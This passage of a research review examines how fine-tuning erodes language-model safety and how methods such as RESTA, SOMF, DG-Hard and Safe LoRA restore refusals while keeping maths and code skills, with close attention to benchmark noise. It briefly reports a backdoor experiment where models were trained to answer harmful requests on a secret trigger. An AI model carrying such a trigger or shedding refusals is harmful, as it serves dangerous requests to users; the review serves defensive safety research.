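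In Tan and colleagues' test on Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on GSM8K, the method lowered the harmful score from 21.5 to 3.5. Maths accuracy fell from 27.27% to 26.58%, a loss of about nine problems. Tan and colleagues don't give the aligned model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If it was close to the 22.74% that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, fine-tuning had added less than five points, and the model kept about 85% of that gain.

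Tan and colleagues also found that a very low harmful score can mean the model is damaged. When they used only harmful prompts, the harmful score dropped sharply, but the model wrote incoherent text. Compressing an Alpaca-tuned model to 4 bits instead of 8 lowered its harmful score from 8.65 to 2.88 and its MMLU score from 47.8 to 28.4.

### Evidence that fine-tuning weakens recognition itself

Before building Q-realign, Tan and colleagues measured how well each layer separated harmful from harmless prompts. They divided the distance between the two groups' average hidden states by the typical spread within each group. Fine-tuning lowered this ratio in most layers, especially when the data contained harmful examples.

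They also had the models write answers directly from their intermediate layers. From about layer 20 onwards, the aligned model refused almost every harmful request. After fine-tuning on data with 5% harmful examples, it refused fewer than 20% even at layer 30. Tan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning blurs the internal distinction between the two kinds of prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the final routing fails.

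The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Guo and colleagues used 100 harmless examples, whereas the largest changes in Tan and colleagues' experiments came from harmful data. A weaker distinction between harmful and harmless prompts can also remain usable. Suppose the group averages are 10 apart with a spread of 2, and fine-tuning leaves them 6 apart with a spread of 3. The ratio falls from 5 to 2, but a classifier could still sort most prompts correctly. Fine-tuning may both suppress refusals and partly erase the model's ability to recognise harmful prompts, and it may erase more when the training data is harmful.

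### Spectral repair: removing noise from the task update

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) argues that much of the damage from fine-tuning comes from noise. Training takes thousands of small steps, each based on a few examples, and random errors accumulate in the weights because nothing in the training objective removes them. The useful part of the task update should lie in a few strong directions, while the noise spreads weakly over all directions.

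Their method, DG-Hard, splits the update to each weight matrix into directions and deletes the weak ones. For a square matrix, it keeps only directions whose strength exceeds

$$\tau \approx 2.858 \times \text{median strength}$$

If the strengths are 9, 4, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the median is 1, so DG-Hard keeps the first two directions and returns the weights to their aligned values in the other three. The threshold comes from a statistical formula for separating a low-rank signal from random noise, so DG-Hard needs no training data or safety examples. It does need an update with background noise, because a merged LoRA update has a strength of zero in most directions, so the threshold would be about zero and DG-Hard would remove almost nothing.

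Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on tasks such as medical questions and reading comprehension. On nine other benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH500, the repair method DG-Hard reversed 81% of the damage from fine-tuning on average and kept 73% of the incidental improvements. They report that it also restored safety on three measures. In this set-up, the same repair can improve maths performance that fine-tuning on another subject had damaged.

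The models kept 97.3% of their fine-tuned scores on the tasks they had been trained for. The share of the gain from fine-tuning that they kept would be lower, because the 97.3% includes what the aligned models could already do.

DG-Hard moves the weights part of the way back to the aligned model. This would bring back refusals whether safety had been suppressed or erased, so we can't tell from DG-Hard which happened. Averaging the fine-tuned and aligned weights reversed 76% of the damage, almost as much as DG-Hard, but kept only 56% of the incidental improvements.

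### How deep the restored safety goes

HyperSafe blocks harmful requests, but the model behind it is as unsafe as before. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where users can't switch the side network off. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the side network and get harmful answers at the original rate. Making each answer begin with "I'm sorry" has the same weakness. One-example training, Q-realign and DG-Hard change the weights themselves, so their effects remain in any copy, although anyone with the weights can fine-tune them away.

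Most of the safety tests use direct requests. Guo and colleagues measured recovery only on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had written, and Tan and colleagues used part of AdvBench, a similar collection. Aliev and colleagues used both collections and BeaverTails, but no jailbreak benchmark. A model could learn to refuse requests worded like these and still answer the same requests when they are disguised. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned maths model, for example, was much less safe on jailbreaks than on direct requests.

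In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained models to give harmful answers whenever a request contained a secret trigger. With the trigger present, the fine-tuned Llama answered 92.7% of harmful requests. After training on the single refusal, which didn't contain the trigger, it answered none. The rate for Qwen fell from 92.7% to 10.6%, and for Mistral from 82.4% to 18.2%. So the repair extended to requests that didn't look like the training example.

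Restored safety may not survive the next round of fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues trained an aligned model on about 10,000 more refusals, its share of safe answers on StrongReject rose from 44.8% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it to 47.0%. If safety gained from thousands of refusals is lost this easily, a repair with one or ten examples is unlikely to last longer. A developer who updates a model regularly would probably have to repair it after each update.

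### How hard the maths tests were

The best maths results come from fairly easy problems. Zhang et al. and Tan et al. used GSM8K, and Guo et al. tested no maths. Aliev et al. and Abro and Tahir included competition problems, but neither paper used AIME or measured how well a model kept a newly learned coding skill.

The lack of hard tests matters less for HyperSafe than for the other methods. Its side network doesn't interfere with the model's calculations, so a long solution is no more at risk than a short one, provided the problem isn't blocked. One-example repair changes the weights through ten training steps on a refusal, and any small errors this causes would probably do more harm on AIME than on GSM8K. Aliev and colleagues found a drop of 5.4 points on competition maths in Llama, which is a reason to test one-example repair on long problems, preferably in a reasoning model that works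 through thousands of tokens before it answers.

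## Whether it matters that the skill was learned with LoRA or with full fine-tuning

A developer who expects to restore safety later could choose LoRA for two reasons. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, training on 100 Alpaca examples damaged refusals far less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so the model should need a smaller correction afterwards. A LoRA update also changes each layer in only a few directions, so a correction might be less likely to overlap with it.

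A low rank alone doesn't make an update easier to miss, though. Suppose a correction $E$ points in a random direction in a layer with $N$ weights. Its expected squared overlap with the task update $\Delta W$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\langle E, \Delta W\rangle_F^2\right] = \frac{\lVert E\rVert_F^2\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{N}$$

This depends on the lengths of the two matrices but not on the rank of $\Delta W$. A LoRA update has fewer directions for a random correction to disturb, but each one holds more of the skill, and the two effects cancel out. LoRA therefore helps only if its update is shorter, or if real corrections, which aren't random, tend to overlap with it less.

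### RESTA after LoRA and after full fine-tuning

In 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-chat on code, maths, and instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They then applied RESTA, which adds half of a safety vector to the weights. To measure safety, they built CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

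| | Aligned | LoRA: fine-tuned | LoRA: restored | Full: fine-tuned | Full: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, average of five models | 2.18 | 33.57 | 13.22 | 22.16 | 4.68 |
| Unsafe answers, code model | 2.18 | 46.39 | 20.93 | 26.98 | 3.85 |
| Unsafe answers, maths model | 2.18 | 31.07 | 10.46 | 12.91 | 1.82 |
| HumanEval, code model | 11.59 | 15.85 | 14.63 | 18.29 | 17.68 |
| GSM8K, maths model | 22.74 | 26.38 | 26.38 | 31.39 | 31.84 |

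The LoRA models were less safe both before and after the repair. RESTA reversed 65% of the average rise in unsafe answers after LoRA and 87% after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models also kept at least as much of their gain in skill. The LoRA models kept 71% of their gain on HumanEval and 100% on GSM8K, while the fully fine-tuned models kept 91% and 105%.

The safety difference also appears on unfamiliar questions. Bhardwaj and colleagues had used 100 CATQA questions to build the safety vectors, so they also tested the models on HarmfulQA, which covers different topics. Adding the vectors cut unsafe answers on HarmfulQA from 18.2% to 5.9% in models trained with LoRA and from 10.6% to 1.5% in models trained with full fine-tuning.

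The difference on code is much less certain, since it depends on one or two test problems. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used DARE to drop part of the task update before adding the safety vector, the order on HumanEval reversed, with the LoRA model keeping 86% of its gain and the fully fine-tuned model 73%. On GSM8K, the fully fine-tuned model again did better, keeping 117% of its gain compared with 75% for the LoRA model.

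### Why the LoRA models may have been less safe

These results contradict Guo and colleagues' finding that LoRA protects refusals. One likely reason is that Bhardwaj and colleagues trained on larger sets, including about 100,000 examples for each of the Chinese and Hindi models. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the protection was already much weaker with 5,000 examples than with 100.

Learning rates could also have contributed. LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, according to *lora primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the software's default training settings instead of tuning them for each method, so either method could have had a poor learning rate. Qi and colleagues had found that higher rates do more damage to safety.

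The LoRA models also learned less, gaining 4.3 points on HumanEval and 3.6 on GSM8K, while the fully fine-tuned models gained 6.7 and 8.7. The LoRA models lost more safety despite learning less, so a larger gain in skill doesn't explain their lower safety. But the unequal gains make it harder to compare the share each group kept, because a loss of one point is a larger share of a smaller gain.

Finally, Bhardwaj and colleagues used different repairs for the two groups of models. They made one safety vector with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, and added each to the models trained the same way. The vectors could have differed in both length and direction, so adding half of each may not have been an equally strong repair. They could have applied each vector to both groups to find out whether the difference came from how the skill was learned or from which vector was added.

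### Subspace-oriented fusion

The group behind NLSR had earlier proposed a method that learns which parts of the task update to keep. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, called it SOMF. For a single fine-tuned model, it computes

$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\, (m \odot \delta_{\text{task}})$$

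The mask $m$ has one entry for each weight, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With $\lambda = 1$, a mask entry of 1 keeps the change fine-tuning made to that weight, and an entry of 0 returns the weight to its aligned value.

A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, so ordinary training can't adjust it. SOMF therefore trains a score $w_i$ for each weight and turns it into a mask entry with some randomness:

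$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\tau}\left(w_i + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right)}$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\tau$ pushes the result closer to 0 or 1. If $w_i = 2$, the mask entry has an 88% chance of exceeding one half, so the model usually keeps most of that change. DPO then adjusts the scores to make safe answers more likely than unsafe ones. One version of SOMF uses the resulting fractions directly, and a binary version rounds them to 0 or 1.

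The training includes no maths or code, so its objective doesn't directly protect either skill. The protection comes from limiting how far the weights can move. As long as $\lambda$ is at most 1, every weight stays between its aligned and fine-tuned values, whereas RESTA can push a weight beyond both.

Yi and colleagues trained a 7B model, WizardLM, with LoRA. They didn't have enough computing power to fully fine-tune a model of that size, so they used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, for full fine-tuning. Neither model had been through safety training, so they first aligned both with DPO. In the table, "safety" is how much GPT-3.5 preferred a model's answers to CATQA questions over its base model's answers on grounds of safety, averaged over five task models. A higher number means safer answers, but the numbers for WizardLM and TinyLlama aren't comparable because the two have different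 base models.

| | LoRA, 7B: HumanEval | GSM8K | Safety | Full, 1.1B: HumanEval | GSM8K | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.2 | 8.7 | 76.2 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 33.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 12.8 | 10.3 | 37.2 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| RESTA | 12.8 | 7.1 | 52.1 | 11.6 | 2.9 | 39.1 |
| SOMF, fractions | 12.3 | 12.2 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SOMF, binary | 11.7 | 10.5 | 77.1 | 10.8 | 15.2 | 43.5 |

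With the binary mask, the LoRA model kept 91% of its gain on HumanEval and the fully fine-tuned model kept 94%. Maths scores didn't fall in either case. SOMF also made the models much safer on average, though not on every task. The fully fine-tuned code model reached a safety score of only 19.2 with the binary mask, compared with 42.2 for RESTA. RESTA also left it slightly better at code.

RESTA hurt maths performance under both kinds of training. The fully fine-tuned model lost 12.2 of the 13.8 points it had gained. The LoRA model lost 3.2 points, twice what it had gained, and its safety on CATQA didn't improve. Yet in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, RESTA didn't lower the maths score under either kind of training. The effect on maths seems to depend more on the model and the safety vector than on whether the developer used LoRA.

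### Which training methods restore safety best

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind one-example repair) compares six ways of restoring safety through training. Four of them, LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, train the model to imitate safe answers. AdaLoRA gives more important matrices a higher rank, and IA3 rescales some of the model's internal values instead of adding matrices. The other two, DPO and ORPO, train the model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and ORPO also trains it to imitate the safe one. All six train small add-ons to a frozen model, so the study can't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but it does show whether a repair depends on how the earlier training was done.

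They started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had become unsafe after training on harmful answers. They merged that training into the weights, then trained each version on 950 examples from an existing safety dataset. The table shows changes in percentage points for four of the six starting versions. "Utility" is the average score on MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

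| Earlier training | Restored with LoRA: unsafe answers | Utility | With AdaLoRA: unsafe answers | Utility | With DPO: unsafe answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −31 | +1.6 | −30 | +5.2 | 0 | −11.9 |
| QLoRA | −26 | −0.4 | −26 | +0.3 | +2 | −4.0 |
| AdaLoRA | −35 | −4.7 | −34 | −2.8 | −76 | −9.9 |
| ORPO | −34 | −3.5 | −32 | −2.2 | −76 | −8.7 |

DPO restored the most safety on two of these versions but didn't make the ones trained with LoRA and QLoRA any safer. It lowered utility in all six, by 7.9 points on average, compared with 5.5 for ORPO, 2.5 for LoRA and almost nothing for AdaLoRA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO generalises better because it teaches the model which answers are safer, whereas imitation can teach it their wording instead. That doesn't explain why DPO failed on the version trained with LoRA. DPO also lowered that version's utility by 11.9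 points without making it safer, so successful refusals can't explain the loss.

DPO did not reduce utility on Gemma-2-9B. ORPO was the only method that had made that model very unsafe, and DPO then lowered its unsafe answers by 39 points while utility rose by 2.1 points.

The choice of safety data mattered as much as the method. When Zhang and colleagues used 500 examples from another dataset, LoRA repair of the LoRA-trained Llama lowered utility by 13.5 points instead of raising it by 1.6, and unsafe answers fell by only 18 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses in utility partly to models no longer following instructions about how to present an answer.

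The results suggest that the effect of a repair can depend on the earlier training method. But none of the models had learned a useful skill before the repair, so the results don't show whether a maths skill learned with LoRA would survive better than one learned with full fine-tuning.

### The advice for models below one billion parameters

Nair and Tao (June 2026) make the strongest recommendation of LoRA on safety grounds. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, they advise developers to use LoRA or similar methods to preserve safety in aligned models with fewer than a billion parameters. But they tested only maths, using benchmarks that contain no harmful requests.

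They trained five models with 135 million to 2 billion parameters on 10,000 maths problems. Their claim about safety rests mainly on Qwen2.5-0.5B and its score on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems with misleading phrasing.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | 35.63 | 39.27 | 38.59 |
| MATH | 24.26 | 26.00 | 22.52 |
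| OrcaMath | 25.00 | 36.00 | 35.60 |

Nair and Tao interpret the score of zero as a collapse of the model's robustness and conclude that full fine-tuning overwrites safety too. But the model had scored only 2.33% before fine-tuning, so its score could not fall far, and LoRA also cut that score by more than half. The starting score is itself suspicious, because one of their sample SVAMP questions requires only a single subtraction, and a model that solves over a third of GSM8K should solve more than 2% of such problems. The grading program may have failed to recognise the model's answers.

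They also argue that LoRA keeps the model close to its original weights, because

$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\lVert B\rVert_F\,\lVert A\rVert_F$$

This is true, but it doesn't limit the size of the update, since training can make $A$ and $B$ arbitrarily large. Freezing the original weights preserves the aligned model but doesn't protect refusals, because users get answers from those weights combined with the LoRA update. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, the LoRA-tuned model was less safe than the fully fine-tuned one.

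The maths results do favour LoRA at some small model sizes. Full fine-tuning lowered a 360M model's OrcaMath score from 11.5 to 9.2, while LoRA raised it to 14.8. But Gemma-2B scored higher with full fine-tuning (24.2) than with LoRA (22.1). Nair and Tao followed common advice in using a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, but they tried only one rate for each method. A lower rate for full fine-tuning might have prevented the drop in the 360M model's score.

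### Whether LoRA learns less and forgets less

Much of this advice is based on the belief that LoRA learns less of a new task but also forgets less of what the model already knew. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found both effects when it trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on several language tasks in turn. Scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned less to begin with.

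This is the closest parallel to restoring safety after learning a skill, because the model had to retain what it had learned earlier while being trained on something else. But each model was trained with the same method throughout, so the result could mean that skills learned with LoRA last longer, or only that later LoRA training does less damage.

A model can forget about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning when both methods teach it the new material equally well. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5B Qwen model learned with either method to answer 168 MMLU questions it had previously got wrong. It forgot the answers to 188 others with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it forgot slightly more with LoRA (286) than with full fine-tuning (264). *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that a model can lose a substantial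 part of its earlier abilities with ordinary LoRA. Penalising changes to the weights that those abilities depend on reduced the forgetting, but a strong penalty made the model learn less, or learn more slowly.

Learning rates may explain much of the disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and saved versions during training. When full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the model's original training, every LoRA version had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they compared only the rates that gave the best task scores, LoRA seemed to forget less, as an earlier study had reported.

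A low learning rate can help for the same reason that a small direct edit does little harm. Halving a small movement of the weights loses about half of the early learning but avoids about three quarters of the forgetting. For a developer who can accept a slightly lower maths score, full fine-tuning at a low learning rate may be as good as LoRA. However, Liu and colleagues measured forgetting of general text and knowledge, and the same may not hold for refusals.

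LoRA does better against other methods that train few weights. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (October 2026) found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three it caused the most, because the learning rate that gave the best task score was unusually high.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score with different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures when the matrices are broken down into directions and strengths. This matters for repairs such as DG-Hard, which edit those directions and suit only updates from full fine-tuning.

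### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would use LoRA and full fine-tuning to train the same aligned model on the same task data, trying several learning rates for each. It would then compare the safety of a LoRA version and a fully fine-tuned version that score the same on the task. Comparing them after an arbitrary number of passes through the data could make either method look safer, even if the number were the same for both. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA and found that harmful answers generally increased in the first two passes and then declined.

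They also found that the safety judge could be wrong. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labelled many of these unsafe. Anyone comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning should therefore check that the answers make sense before counting them.

A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model with equal skill may still differ in how much safety they have lost. A developer choosing between the two methods would want to consider that difference, because a model that has lost more safety needs a stronger repair. To learn whether skill gained with one method is easier to keep, researchers would need pairs of models that had the same task score and the same harmfulness score before the repair.

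The repair must also be the same for both versions of the model. For RESTA, each safety vector should be tested on both versions at several strengths, and the share of the skill gain that each version keeps should be compared where their harmfulness scores are equal. Repairs that use training should be tested in all four combinations, with LoRA and full fine-tuning each tried on both versions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA and full fine-tuning as repairs, as did Mou and colleagues, but neither used matched models that had learned the same skill in different ways. Repeating each run several times would show whether a difference of one or two points is more than chance.

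## Whether the measured losses in maths and code are real

A benchmark score can fall after safety restoration even if the model is as capable as before. The model may have missed a few more problems by chance, reached its output limit before answering, written its answer in a form the grading program didn't recognise, or refused to answer. Similar errors affect the harmful score, so the tests can create part of an apparent trade-off between safety and skill.

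### How many problems a difference represents

HumanEval has 164 problems, so each one is worth 0.61 points. When Bhardwaj and colleagues applied RESTA to their fully fine-tuned code model, its score went from 18.29 to 17.68 because it solved 29 problems instead of 30. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Huang and colleagues found that the score fell from 40.00 to 13.33 after DirectRefusal training, or from 12 problems to four.

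If a model solves a proportion $p$ of $N$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error of a benchmark score is the typical distance between that score and the model's average on an unlimited supply of similar problems. It is about 1.4 points for a score of 43 on GSM8K, 3.1 points for a score of 19 on HumanEval and 8.9 points for a score of 40 on AIME.

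When two similar models are scored on the same test, their scores share some of their random error, because the same problems tend to be hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The usual threshold for calling a difference statistically significant is 1.96 standard errors. The last column of the table applies the rule of thumb and this threshold to some of the reported losses.

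| Repair and test | Scores | Problems lost | Points lost | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA (Bhardwaj and colleagues), HumanEval | 18.29 → 17.68 | 1 of 164 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| RESTA (Wu and colleagues), HumanEval | 19.02 → 14.88 | 7 of 164 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| RESTA (Wu and colleagues), GSM8K | 43.06 → 41.93 | 15 of 1,319 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| IRR, GSM8K | 43.06 → 42.91 | 2 of 1,319 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| SafeChain, AIME 2024 | 40.00 → 30.00 | 3 of 30 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
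| DirectRefusal, AIME 2024 | 40.00 → 13.33 | 8 of 30 | 26.7 | 17.5 |
| SafeChain, MATH500 | 91.60 → 87.40 | 21 of 500 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| DirectRefusal, MATH500 | 91.60 → 48.80 | 214 of 500 | 42.8 | 2.4 |

Only the last three losses are larger than chance would easily produce. RESTA's loss on code in the second row is borderline. Wu and colleagues' HumanEval scores are all consistent with averaging over ten answers per problem, which would reduce the noise. In Wang's worked example for HumanEval, a difference must reach eight points to stand out from the noise when each model answers each problem once, but two to four points can be enough when each answers many times.

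The rule is unreliable for a test as small as AIME, where counting the problems whose results changed works better. If the DirectRefusal model failed eight problems that s1.1-32B had solved and solved no new ones, the probability of such a one-sided result by luck is under 1%. If it failed all 12 that s1.1-32B had solved and solved four others, the probability is about 8%. Huang and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell which happened, but the very large loss on MATH500 makes a real loss on AIME very likely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing these question-by-question differences with their standard errors.

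Even published standard errors may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that they are 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluations, which would make the true standard errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

### How hard it is to show that nothing was lost

A loss too small to distinguish from chance may still be real. IRR lowered the GSM8K score by 0.15 points, but with a margin of 2.7 points either way, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.5. Fine-tuning had added about 20 points, so even a 2.8-point loss would leave the model with 86% of that gain. The margin is probably narrower, because a repaired model is more like its original than two models in Wang's sample usually are to each other.

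To claim that a repair does no harm, a researcher should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits of this kind. With one answer per problem, a margin of one point on a test like GSM8K would require about 9,400 problems, seven times as many as GSM8K has.

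The share of the gain that a model keeps is even noisier when the gain is small. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, full fine-tuning raised the HumanEval score by 6.7 points, or 11 problems. Each problem changes the share kept by nine percentage points, and one standard error in the score changes it by about 45. We therefore can't tell from their figures, 91% for the fully fine-tuned model and 71% for the LoRA model, which model kept more of its gain.

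### The same model can get different scores

Reasoning models usually choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary even when nothing else changes. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 ten times. It averaged 52.3, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, or about two problems. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that answers can vary even when a model always chooses the most likely word.

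Test conditions also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that AIME scores differed by up to eight points between computing clusters, and that s1.1-7B scored 22.2 with one testing program and 17.7 with another.

Some of the dispute over SafeChain comes from differences like these. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 8B DeepSeek model improved from 16.7 to 43.3 on AIME after SafeChain training, whereas Jeung and colleagues found a drop from 53.3 to 36.7. The two groups' scores after training differ by only two problems, but their scores before training differ by 11, even though both tested the same released model. That gap is too large for ordinary variation between runs, so their test conditions must have differed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well the model performed before safety training.

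### Whether maths suffers more than code

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Safe LoRA removed 47% of the maths score (GSM8K) and 37% of the code score (HumanEval), while RESTA removed 3% and 22%. Safe LoRA seems to have hurt maths more than code, and RESTA the reverse.

But these percentages partly reflect what the models could do before fine-tuning. The aligned model already had about 61% of the fine-tuned model's code score and 53% of its maths score. Completely undoing the fine-tuning would therefore lower the code score by about 39% and the maths score by 47%, even though both skills would lose everything they had gained. Safe LoRA's percentages are close to these, so they don't show that maths skills are easier to lose than code skills.

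The Safe LoRA maths score may also be a mistake. The Safe LoRA results for the maths model and for a model trained on Chinese instructions are identical in every column, although the two were tested on different tasks. Every other GSM8K score in the comparison matches a whole number of correct answers out of 1,319, but the Safe LoRA score of 22.61% falls between 298 correct answers (22.59%) and 299 (22.67%). The figure probably comes from the Chinese test, which would leave the size of the maths loss unknown. The code results still suggest that Safe LoRA undid most of the fine-tuning, and Yi and colleagues found a large maths loss in a different experiment.

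Other repairs don't show a consistent order between maths and code losses either. When Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals with full fine-tuning, it lost 29% of its MATH500 score and 3% of its HumanEval score. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek model on GPT-3.5's safe answers, it lost 5% of its MATH500 score and 63% of its LiveCodeBench score. In the same run, its score on HumanEval, the other code test, rose by 23 points.

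### How unfinished and unreadable answers lower a score

A model gets credit for a maths problem only if it finishes its answer within the limit on length, gets the answer right, and writes it in a form that the grader recognises. The measured score is therefore

$$P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{correct})$$

In an invented example, a fine-tuned model finishes 95% of its answers, gets 90% of those right, and the grader recognises 98% of the correct ones, for a score of 83.8. After safety training, the model finishes only 75% of its answers and the grader recognises only 90% of the correct ones. The score falls 23 points to 60.8, even though the model still gets 90% of its finished answers right.

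A short token limit can also hide some of the damage to a model's reasoning. If safety training makes the model reason more briefly, it may finish more of its answers within the limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that tighter limits lower the scores of reasoning models, especially on problems that need long solutions. They allowed most models 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, which introduced DGR, allowed 5,000 in its tests.

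Some of the DGR results look like missing answers. Most questions in MMLU-Pro, one of the tests, have ten options, so random guessing should score about 10%. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3%. The test has more than 12,000 questions, so bad luck can't explain a score that far below guessing. The model was probably refusing, running out of tokens or writing answers that the grader couldn't use. Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the score of the aligned model it came from. Because MMLU-Pro counts towards the DGR team's average reasoning score, these failures affect their main result.

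### An aligned model that scored too low

The DGR team also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the aligned model from which other researchers made s1.1-7B, and reported a MATH500 score of 19.2. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.1 for the same model, and Mou and colleagues measured 71.2. But for s1.1-7B, the DGR team's score of 81.4 is close to Hochlehnert and colleagues' 80.8.

The 5,000-token limit probably doesn't explain the low score, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct doesn't write long chains of thought. The prompt or the grading is a more likely cause. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do worse without their chat template, the fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

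How much of its maths gain the restored model kept depends heavily on the baseline. After training on DirectRefusal rewritten in its own words, s1.1-7B scored 65.6 on MATH500. With the DGR team's baseline, fine-tuning had added 62 points and the model kept 75% of them. With Hochlehnert and colleagues' baseline, fine-tuning had added only about four points, and the restored model scored more than 11 points below the aligned model. The test conditions differed, so an exact share would mean little, but the restored model probably kept none of its gain.

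Huang and colleagues' score for their aligned model may have the same problem. They report 65.2 on MATH500 for Qwen-32B-Instruct, 12 points below Hochlehnert and colleagues' score for the 7B model in the same family. A model more than four times as large should score higher. If its true score is at least the 7B model's 77.1, the SafeChain version of s1.1-32B kept at most 71% of its MATH500 gain, not the 84% that Huang and colleagues' figures imply. DirectRefusal's damage would also look worse. Its fall from 91.6 to 48.8 doesn't depend on the aligned model's score, so an error in that score can't account for the loss.

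### One method, two very different costs

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues published a study of how test choices affect conclusions about fine-tuning and safety. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, using LoRA at two ranks and on two selections of layers. They saved the models after each of five passes through the data, then applied Safe LoRA. To measure safety, they asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four collections and had Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, judge the answers.

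For each model and task, they report two versions repaired with Safe LoRA, the safest and the most accurate. The table shows their GSM8K results, with accuracy before the harmful score in each pair.

| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safest repair | Share of gain kept | Most accurate repair | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 31.1 / 5.7 | 82% | 32.7 / 7.2 | 88% |
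| Llama-8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 17% | 67.8 / 3.2 | 97% |
| Qwen-4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 135% | 79.1 / 6.9 | 142% |
| Qwen-8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 82% | 81.6 / 5.9 | 115% |

For Llama-8B, one version of Safe LoRA kept 17% of the maths gain and another kept 97%. The first version scored 18 points lower in maths, and its rate of harmful answers was only 0.7 points lower, a difference of about 13 questions that could easily be chance. A developer would have no reason to prefer this slightly safer version, but a paper that reported only that one would make Safe LoRA appear to lose most of the maths gain.

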